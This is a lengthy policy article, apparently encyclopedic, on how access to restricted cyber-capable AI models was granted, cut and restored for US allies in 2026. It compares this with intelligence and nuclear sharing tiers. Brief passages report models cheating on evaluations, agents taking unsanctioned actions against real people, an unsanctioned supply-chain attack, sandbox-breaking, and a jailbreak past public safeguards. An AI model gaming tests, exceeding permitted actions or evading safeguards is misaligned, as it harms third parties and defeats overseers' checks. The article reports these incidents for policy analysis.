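# Tiered Allied Access to AI Models with Dangerous Cyber Capabilities

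## What cyber-capable models do and why allies want them

Under tiered allied access, the maker of an AI model, or the government with authority over that maker, lets some countries use the model earlier or on better terms than others. This became a practical matter in 2026, when cyber-capable models arrived. These models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities at or near expert level with little human help. The American company Anthropic announced the best known of them, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026, and kept it from the public because of the damage people could do by misusing it. Friendly governments wanted it to defend their own networks. Over the following months allied users gained access, lost it and partly regained it, under rules that officials and companies mostly did not publish.

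### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner does not want. In a buffer overflow, for example, a program copies more data into a block of memory than it can hold and overwrites whatever lies next to it. An exploit is input or code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, for instance by overwriting memory in a pattern that makes the machine run an attacker's commands. A patch is a correction to the software that protects only the machines whose owners install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about.

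Finding a flaw and building an exploit for it are different skills. The distinction is central to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. An attacker needs both skills, while a defender mainly needs to find flaws. Building an exploit still helps the defender, because a working one proves that a suspected flaw is real and shows how much harm it could do. A security team checking its own server may therefore type the same request as a criminal probing someone else's, and the answer is equally useful to both.

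Until recently, exploits took enough work to write that defenders could tolerate slow patching. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered vulnerabilities, while organisations have taken weeks or months to install patches. Such delays are much less tolerable when a model can produce an exploit within hours. Attackers also need less skill. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic engineers with no security training could ask Mythos Preview for a way into a system in the evening and have a complete exploit the next morning. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this. The ability came with general improvement at writing and reasoning about code, so any company that builds a good enough programming model should expect it to have the same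 ability.

### What the tests measured

The fullest outside measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its April 2026 paper *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In one, a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the hardest level, which no model could complete before April 2025.

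A real intrusion combines many skills that such puzzles test one at a time, so AISI built a simulated corporate network, or cyber range, named "The Last Ones". A full takeover takes 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average; the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The range was easier than most real targets because the model started inside the network, faced no active defenders, and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself, but left open whether it could beat a well-defended one.

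A month later, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved state) of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. Both Mythos checkpoints had the same name, so permission to use "Mythos Preview" could cover a much stronger model than the version a government had examined.

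A model's computing budget matters as much as its version. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper behind the two ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that performance rose log-linearly with computing effort. Each time the effort was multiplied by the same factor, it produced a roughly equal gain, with no sign of a plateau. A customer who can pay for longer runs therefore gets a more capable attacker from the same model.

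AISI also estimates time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, that a model completes with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. It is hard to tell by how much, because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, each worth eight hours or more of expert work, on every attempt, and the test had no harder tasks. AISI also reported in July 2026 that models had cheated in every one of its cyber capability evaluations, so raw success rates need some checking before anyone bases a rule on them.

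Analysts disagree about how much of this was new. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit building, into an index. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead. The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 large organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was then giving defenders up to $100 million in usage credits through its partner programme, Project Glasswing, and older models might have found many of the same bugs with that much funding. In curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage for defenders lies mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement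 of which flaws are serious.

That weakens the allies' case somewhat, because the best-established part of the advance is the part an attacker most needs, and a defender could do a fair amount of bug-hunting with models already on sale. Later versions have strengthened the case again. Mythos 5, launched in June, scored only modestly above Mythos Preview on Anthropic's cyber tests, and Mythos 5.1, from September, matched or exceeded Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, made a clearer difference to people looking for bugs. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, who said the model had roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery figures. A security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that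 Mythos found.

As of December 2026, Mythos 5.2 is the strongest restricted model with published cyber results. The strongest public models include the related Claude Fable 5.2 and the latest model in OpenAI's Astra series.

### Why allies have a claim

Allied governments, banks and hospitals run largely the same software as American ones. According to Digital Watch, the first flaws that Mythos Preview found included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system common in firewalls, and a 16-year-old one in the video library FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux to gain complete control of a machine from an ordinary user's account. When Anthropic announced the model, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched, so a private American company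 knew of flaws in computers around the world that their owners could not yet fix.

A fix also has to reach everyone. Once a software maker publishes a patch, attackers can compare the new code with the old and work out what was wrong, so any machine without the patch is at greater risk than before. Allies are exposed through one another's networks too, because an intruder in one country's defence ministry can read what other countries have sent there.

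For common software, allies need the patches but not the model. If Microsoft or the Linux maintainers use Mythos and ship the fixes, a hospital in Denmark benefits without using the model itself. But vendors won't find flaws in code and settings that exist only in an ally's own systems, such as a national tax database or the configuration of one ministry's cloud. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several frontier models to test a staging copy of their research platform and found a misconfiguration of this kind, which would have let malicious actors impersonate other users.

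Just Security adds a political reason for allies to want access. A government that cannot use the best models for defence has to expect others to use comparable ones against it, and European allies left out of the first release asked why a private American firm should make decisions so important to their national security.

On 22 June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the United States and four of its closest allies, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that frontier models would transform both attack and defence (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026). "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. Most of their advice was familiar: exposing fewer systems to the internet, patching faster, replacing software that no longer gets updates, tightening control over who can log in, and rehearsing for a breach. They also told organisations to use AI in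 their own defence, because adversaries were already using it. The warning did not cover who would have access to the strongest tools. Ten days earlier, a US export-control order had barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two best models, and four of the six officials who signed the warning led agencies outside the United States.

### Three kinds of access

"Access" covers several different things in these disputes. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank, separates them by who is asking.

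A government may want to examine a model before release to learn what capabilities are coming and whether they threaten national security. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary preview in which the American government sees the most capable models before any other "trusted partner". Trusted partners are organisations or countries approved for restricted or early access. The threshold for which models count is classified. The European Union's AI Act also lets the EU's AI Office evaluate models, but under powers set out in published law.

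An outside evaluator wants access to check whether the model is as safe as its maker believes and whether its safeguards hold. The evaluator needs deep access for a short period and must be able to contain what it is testing. In 2026, AISI disclosed that agents under its own cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on.

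Defenders want to use the model every day on their own systems. They are by far the largest group, and their access does the most to get flaws fixed.

A country can have one of these kinds of access without the others. In September 2026, AISI, a UK government body that evaluates models, lost early access to an Anthropic model for the first time. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reported that comparable American organisations had received the model. The week before, OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release. British officials saw a protectionist turn among US companies, though Anthropic had given no public reason for its decision. Fully restoring AISI's testing access would still not have let British hospitals or power companies use Mythos 5.1, so promising an ally "access" means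 little without specifying which kind.

### Weights, hosting and versions

A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its maker, train away its refusals and make further copies. Makers of restricted models therefore keep the weights and offer hosted access, in which customers send requests over a network to machines the provider controls. The provider can log requests, refuse some, or close the account. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 in this form to vetted American public-sector security teams, through an Amazon cloud region for US government work (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 30 November 2026). None of these controls applies to an open-weight model, whose maker has published the weights for anyone to download.

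Hosting lets a company offer the same model in more than one version. Anthropic wrote when it released the 5.2 pair that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is for the general public, and its classifiers (filter programs) block high-risk requests, such as writing an exploit or carrying out a penetration test (an attack on a system with its owner's permission). When a cybersecurity request is blocked, an older and weaker model answers instead. Mythos has "the safeguards lifted in some areas" for approved users, and organisations apply for it through a verification programme.

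Anthropic sets the line between the two and adjusts it. In early tests Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, according to Pogorelec, while the company said the safeguards were as robust as before. Mythos is also not the only model with the underlying ability. When asked to rediscover 1,829 already published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, and Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off found 81.3%. Much of the difference between a public tier and a restricted one is therefore in the filters and the checks on who holds the account. A user who talks a public model past its filters, which practitioners call a jailbreak, gets higher-tier access without approval.

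### Two older systems for sharing dangerous things

Governments have faced this kind of problem before. The Five Eyes began as a partnership in signals intelligence, the interception of communications. Britain and the United States formalized their wartime cooperation in the 1946 UKUSA agreement, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined over the following decade. The members share far more with one another than with other friendly states, and they mark documents to control who may read them and pass them on. The law blog Alston Privacy notes that their cyber agencies now also coordinate on threat intelligence and issue joint guidance.

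US nuclear cooperation grew out of a similar bargain in the 1950s. The United States supplies other countries with reactors, fuel and know-how for civilian use under agreements required by the Atomic Energy Act. In return, the partner promises peaceful use, accepts inspection, and grants the United States a prior consent right, which means the partner needs US approval before it transfers the material to a third country or reprocesses it. These conditions exist because an enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can, with more work, make material for a bomb.

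Sharing intelligence, nuclear reactors or cyber-capable models with allies benefits the holder, but the holder loses if what it shares spreads further. An intercepted message helps an ally stop an attack, but a leak can alert the target and permanently cut off the source. Selling a reactor brings trade and influence, though it may also bring the buyer closer to a nuclear weapon. An ally can use a cyber-capable model to repair software that Americans also depend on, but anyone who steals a password to the model can use it to search that software for a way in.

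## How allied access was granted, cut and restored in 2026

Anthropic alone chose the first users of its cyber-capable models. By the summer the US government was making some of these decisions, and from August it reportedly had a non-public framework for them. There were four versions of the restricted models in 2026, and permission to use one did not always carry over to the next. Officials and journalists often called all of them "Mythos".

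| Restricted model | Public sibling | Release | Under the 12 June order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | None | 7 April | No |
| Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | 9 June | Yes, until 30 June |
| Mythos 5.1 | Fable 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| Mythos 5.2 | Fable 5.2 | 9 November | No |

### Project Glasswing

The first named partners were all American. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, listed eleven, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Partners could use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own code and in open-source code, and to run penetration tests. When the free credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Open-source maintainers could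 apply to join. The announcement included no equivalent route for foreign governments, though Anthropic wrote that governments across the world had a role and that it was already discussing the model with US officials.

Britain got in early through AISI, but only as an evaluator.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Many of them maintain code that other organisations and governments rely on, and the expansion brought in the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware sectors. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, which the announcement did not list. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at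 about 200 and reported that Anthropic would not name the additions, so an allied government could not tell from the announcement which of its own power or water companies had the model.

Anthropic wrote that it widened the programme after several weeks of work with its partners, open-source maintainers and the US government. It did not explain what part officials played in choosing participants, so the government may have influenced allied access before it issued any rule on the subject.

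### The offer to ENISA

The European Union's institutions had more trouble getting access. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Anthropic had turned down a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Anthropic's meeting with the European Commission in San Francisco on 29 May went better. On 1 June Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing and become the first EU agency with access.

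An ENISA official confirmed that the agency had no active access to the model yet, and the EU first had to set up a secure way of using it, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. In Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, a source said the two sides were still working out terms and conditions. One open question, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, was how much access Anthropic itself would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. This was a reasonable worry, because a hosted model can only search code that its user sends to the provider's machines.

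Sources disagree about which version Anthropic offered. Digital Watch described the model unveiled in April, which was Mythos Preview. Brandstätter (2026), in *EU cybersecurity agency set to get access to Anthropic’s AI model*, called it the "forthcoming" Mythos model, which suggests Mythos 5, released eight days later. Two later accounts, German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* and Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026), name Mythos 5. They may all be partly right, because Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that Anthropic offered Mythos Preview users an upgrade to Mythos 5 on 9 June. A place in Glasswing would therefore have led to Mythos 5 whichever model the negotiators had in mind.

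### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI had its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which Axios described in June as a two-tier system. The public used the ordinary GPT-5.5. Security researchers and organisations that passed OpenAI's vetting could use a version with reduced safeguards to hunt for bugs, study malware and take apart attackers' tools. Anthropic had no formal vetting programme of this kind at the time, and organisations had spent two months lobbying it for access to Mythos Preview.

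OpenAI also approached the Europeans before Anthropic had made them an offer. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission to offer access to the company's new model. He told IAPP that OpenAI wanted to help member states defend their institutions, utilities and other important infrastructure. By 1 July the Commission had GPT-5.5-Cyber, as its spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. The EU was still waiting for Anthropic's model.

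### The executive order of 2 June

On the day Anthropic widened Glasswing, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, decides which models qualify.

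In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework for AI developers. A company could ask the government whether a model under development was covered. It could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose the partners for early access. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the limit was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it.

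The order is about American cyber defence. It directs agencies to protect federal systems and to help state authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It does not mention allied governments, either as trusted partners or as parties to consult, but it does not exclude them. It also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, which could help allies indirectly.

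The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance of new models. It also creates no enforceable rights, so a company or country left off a list of trusted partners could not use it to sue.

### The order of 12 June

Ten days later the government used a compulsory power instead. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter (News Times, 2026). The ban covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

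The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The administration said Anthropic did not take Amazon's concerns seriously enough. Anthropic disputed how much the bypass mattered. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models already on the market could find the same vulnerabilities. That suggests the bypass gave attackers little new capability, though the comparison is Anthropic's own.

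The official reason for the restrictions was foreign espionage. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Lutnick's letter warned of use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. These reports can both be true if the letter named a general danger without supporting facts. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

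Anthropic then shut off access to both models for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. A login can show roughly where someone is but not their nationality, and a business account may serve employees from a dozen countries.

The order did not cover Mythos Preview. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that some early partners kept access, including Cisco, which makes network equipment, and Dragos, which protects industrial systems. For a time, an older restricted model stayed available while its replacement, and even the public model with strong filters, did not. Constantin and Chatham House both describe the EU as losing access. ENISA had no active access in early June, so it probably lost an offer rather than a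 working account.

#### The legal basis

Export controls usually apply to goods, software and technical knowledge that leave the country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains how Commerce extended them to a hosted model. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can notify a company by private letter that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Lutnick's letter relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the letter applied to all foreign nationals, so a Danish hospital needed the same licence as a Chinese intelligence unit. The category includes anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful resident and any organisation not incorporated in the United States.

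It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. BIS had earlier classed cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. If a company in California shows controlled source code to a foreign engineer, US rules treat this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country. But that rule applies only when the company releases the technology itself, and a Fable user receives only answers, not the weights or the code.

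Commerce could reply that access can lead to a copy, because users can together send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with compiled software, which the deemed-export rule leaves out even though an engineer can, with much work, turn it back into source code. The essay describes the order's legal backing as novel and uncertain. If so, Commerce had much stronger legal authority over allied copies of the weights than over allied use of a model on American machines.

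Members of Congress and a private company challenged the order within two weeks. In an 18 June letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked Commerce for its full legal basis and whether it had followed the statutory process of interagency review and public notice. The BIS under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, as S&P Global (2026) reported in July. The company, Legion Legaltech, sued in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

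### The G7 talks

G7 leaders met at Evian-les-Bains in France while the ban was in force. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) described talks there on exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. The account relies on three unnamed diplomats. One said delegates had raised the idea mainly with Lutnick, around the opening dinner. Another said the partners could be countries or companies.

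Whether the partners are countries or companies makes a large difference. If a country is the partner, its government can decide which ministries, hospitals and banks use the model. If the partners are companies, the US government and the model's maker choose which of another country's institutions get access, and that country's government may have no say. The diplomats expected no statement on the subject, and two weeks later Chatham House was still describing attempts to negotiate a scheme.

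The executive order used the phrase "trusted partners" differently, to mean simply those who get a covered model early. Lutnick soon used it more narrowly.

### Restoration in June and July

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. He had decided that safeguards were good enough "to permit certain trusted partners to access the Claude Mythos 5 Model" (quoted in Reddie, 2026). An annex to the letter listed the organisations that could use the model without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that foreign employees of Anthropic and the listed organisations could also use Mythos 5, that the controls on Fable 5 would stay in place, and that Lutnick could change the list "at any time".

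According to Chatham House, all the recipients so far were American. The US government had in effect switched from judging individuals by nationality to judging organisations by name. A British engineer working for a listed American company could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but a British government agency could not.

On the same day, OpenAI held back its new GPT-5.6 models, although no export order required it to. The company at first limited them to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes OpenAI as saying it did this at the government's request. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, quotes OpenAI's objection that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The government reportedly approved a broad release on 8 July.

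Commerce ended the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. Under Lutnick's letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export or transfer either one. Lutnick's public explanation, reported by Fortune (2026), was that the government had worked with the company to ensure "alignment" with US interests. According to DW, the letter linked the decision to Anthropic's agreement to look for and deal with security risks. Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, stopped the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, quick warnings about new bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

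Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to the approved US organisations. The licence requirement had gone, so export law allowed allies to receive Mythos 5, but Anthropic and the US government had not yet settled whether they would. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to expand access to other domestic and international partners. Regnier said on 1 July that the Commission looked forward to intensifying its talks with the company.

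Accounts of the dates differ because they merge these steps. The German Marshall Fund dates the limited return of Mythos 5 to 30 June, but Lutnick's first letter and Anthropic's timeline both date the approval to 26 June. The licence requirement lasted 18 days for most users, but ENISA waited until September for access.

### The August framework

The executive order's deadline for the voluntary framework fell at the start of August. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the administration reportedly finished the framework early that month and declined to publish it. In September, organisations from the left and the right asked for its release in a letter first shared with Semafor (*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, 2026).

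Membership of the "trusted partner" programme was also secret. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that places were highly sought after by American companies and that people outside the administration were confused about how the programme worked. Allies knew even less. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered, who had been able to read it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A foreign ministry that asked an American company for a model could not know whether a refusal was the company's decision or the US government's.

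The Center for American Progress argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The government had just forced one company to withdraw two models, so the next company to receive a request had good reason to comply, and OpenAI did comply two weeks later. But the order disclaims compulsory licensing, and nobody has shown that the framework contains penalties. The think tank also concedes that another administration might have acted similarly over Mythos. Its stronger objection is that nobody can check for abuse. The Department of War had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and was fighting the company in court. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether a decision reflects a security judgement or hostility to the company.

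### Britain and the EU in September

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public on 1 September and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences. Within ten days it emerged that AISI had not tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, and that ENISA could finally use Mythos 5.

Reports differ on why Britain was excluded. Semafor reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model. A month later, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that the White House had ordered US companies to stop sharing their latest models with British safety officials, and that Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 as a result. These accounts could both be true, since a company under such an order would also decline. However, Butcher dates the order to September,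 and any test before the release on 1 September would have had to begin in August. OpenAI also let AISI test GPT-6 Astra at about the same time, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on every company. An earlier instruction, or one to Anthropic alone, would fit the known events better. The British government did not publicly accuse anyone, and a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic.

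The EU's access is better documented because the Commission confirmed it. Regnier announced on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). He added that ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) measures the three months from the model's release to selected partners in June.

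Nine days earlier, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, a newer version of Mythos 5. Nieuws.nl reported that ENISA would not have access to it for the time being. The practical loss was probably small, because the two versions performed similarly on Anthropic's cyber tests. But the gap showed that an agreement covering one version might leave an ally a version behind. Regnier also mentioned only testing the model, not using it in daily defence.

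Nobody has published a reason for the three-month wait. The EU had to arrange secure use of the model, and Anthropic was coordinating with the US government on its foreign partners. Either could explain much of the wait. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to demand access to models under the AI Act. There is no sign that it used this power here, and Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic.

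### From October to Mythos 5.2

The evidence for Britain's readmission is a Telegraph report of 11 October, which said the Trump administration had restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Butcher, who relayed the story, wrote that the restoration followed private lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. If the report is accurate, it supports the claim that Washington was behind the exclusion, because the administration could not have restored access that only the companies had refused.

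On 6 October, Anthropic formalized its own rules by launching an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three access tiers. Security teams apply for a tier based on the work they do. Anthropic promised every tier access to Mythos 5.1 and later models, with filters that block fewer requests, and said existing Glasswing members would move to the Specialized Access tier. If ENISA counts as a member, as Bloomberg's June report implied, this should have ended its exclusion from Mythos 5.1.

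Mythos 5.2 was released under this system on 9 November. The October notice does not mention applicants' nationality. Anthropic's 30 November offer through Amazon's government cloud was narrower, covering only vetted American public-sector teams. An allied ministry doing identical work would have to get access through the general programme. Also in November, OpenAI gave NATO access, adding a military alliance to the countries, agencies and companies already using restricted American models.

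### Who decided, by what rule and with what appeal

| Step | Who decided | Published rule | Way to contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, April and June | Anthropic, in contact with US officials | Broad aims; security requirements not listed | None described |
| Ban of 12 June | Commerce Secretary | Export regulations, applied by private letter | Licence application or lawsuit |
| Partial return of 26 June | Commerce Secretary | A list, with no published criteria | None described |
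| GPT-5.6 preview, June | OpenAI, at the government's request | None | None described |
| August framework | Federal agencies; the NSA director decides which models are covered | Executive order public, framework not | Order creates no enforceable right |
| ENISA's access, September | Anthropic, after talks with the Commission; US role unclear | None | Negotiation |
| AISI's exclusion and return | Anthropic or the White House | None | Reportedly, lobbying by a minister |
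| Verification tiers, October | Anthropic | Three tiers, open to application | None in the notice |

The 12 June ban was the most severe of these decisions, and it had the clearest legal route for a challenge. But under the letter, Anthropic, as the exporter, had to apply for a licence, so a hospital or cyber agency in an allied country had to rely on the company to apply on its behalf. A legal-technology business filed the only lawsuit on record, and the controls ended before it could help allies much.

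Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process set by statute, with transparent rules and technical evidence. It described no appeal process for applicants to its own programme. A foreign government that Anthropic turns down can ask again, go to OpenAI or take the matter up in Washington, and allied governments did all three in 2026.

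## Sorting countries and capabilities into tiers

Lutnick's letter of 26 June 2026 came with a list of organisations that could use Mythos 5, but no criteria for inclusion. Older sharing systems also had to sort partners, and most used criteria that outsiders could read. These systems differ in what a country must show to get in, what it gains, and whether an excluded country can join later.

### UKUSA's second and third parties

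The 1946 UKUSA agreement committed Britain and the United States to share what they produced from foreign communications, from raw intercepts to translated messages, unless both agreed to leave something out. The NSA calls its British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand counterparts second parties. A third party is an agency in another country that has its own agreement with the NSA. Third parties have no general right to see what the NSA collects, and they trade case by case, usually on a subject that interests both sides, such as a terrorist group or a hostile neighbour's army.

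Neither government published an entry test for second parties, and there may never have been one. The 1946 text already treated the British dominions differently from third parties, and no second parties have been added since the 1950s. A third party can get more access by offering something the NSA wants, such as a listening post in a useful place, but there is no known procedure for becoming a second party.

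The best-known complaint came from Germany. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that Germany was a third party, and that the NSA could and often did intercept the communications of most third parties. After reports that the agency had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, her government asked the United States for a mutual no-spying agreement but did not get one.

This kind of sorting is easy to run because officials do not have to argue over each item with a second party. But it favors countries whose spy agencies have long trusted each other, and that trust is unrelated to how badly a country's hospitals or power companies need protection.

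### The "substantial progress" test

For nuclear weapons, Congress wrote the test into law. Until 1958 the Atomic Energy Act stopped the government from giving any ally important information about weapon design. Congress then created two levels of military sharing, which are still in force in the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*. (Restricted Data is the legal term for secret information about nuclear weapons and the material in them.)

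At the lower level, an ally or a regional defence organisation can receive what it needs to make defence plans, train troops, assess an enemy's nuclear forces and build compatible delivery systems such as aircraft or missiles. The ally must be making "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defence, and the president must find that the sharing will promote US security without unreasonable risk.

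The higher level covers information that would improve the ally's own ability to design and build weapons. To receive it, the ally must meet the same conditions and have made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". A separate section of the U.S. Code sets the same test for transfers of non-nuclear parts of weapons. The congressional committee behind the amendment wrote in its report that a country needed its own laboratories, factories, test site and trained staff, and had to be able to make several types of weapon. Theoretical knowledge and a few test explosions would not be enough.

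Only Britain could pass. The amendment became law on 2 July 1958, and the next day Eisenhower (1958) noted that Britain had made substantial progress and that a proposed agreement would improve its capabilities. Other NATO allies got the lower level. At a 1961 hearing on an agreement with France, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy compared it to earlier agreements with West Germany, the Netherlands, Turkey, Greece and Italy. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that American officials had opened the talks with France under the lower-level provision, to improve the training and readiness of French NATO forces.

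France exploded its first bomb in 1960, and President de Gaulle resented being left out of the nuclear partnership between Washington and London. The United States sold France some help outside the weapons field, including enriched uranium for a land-based prototype of a submarine reactor. When Washington later decided to sell France a nuclear-powered submarine, Time's *Sighted Sub* reported that the joint committee was firmly against sharing nuclear know-how with France and might block the sale. Its chairman, Chet Holifield, tied his objection to the political structure of the receiving countries, which is not part of the statutory test. Passing the test only makes an ally eligible, since the president and Congress can still refuse.

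The test is sound because a country that already makes several kinds of bomb can learn more without adding to the number of nuclear powers. The drawback is that a country could move up a tier only by building nuclear weapons, which American policy otherwise tried to discourage.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

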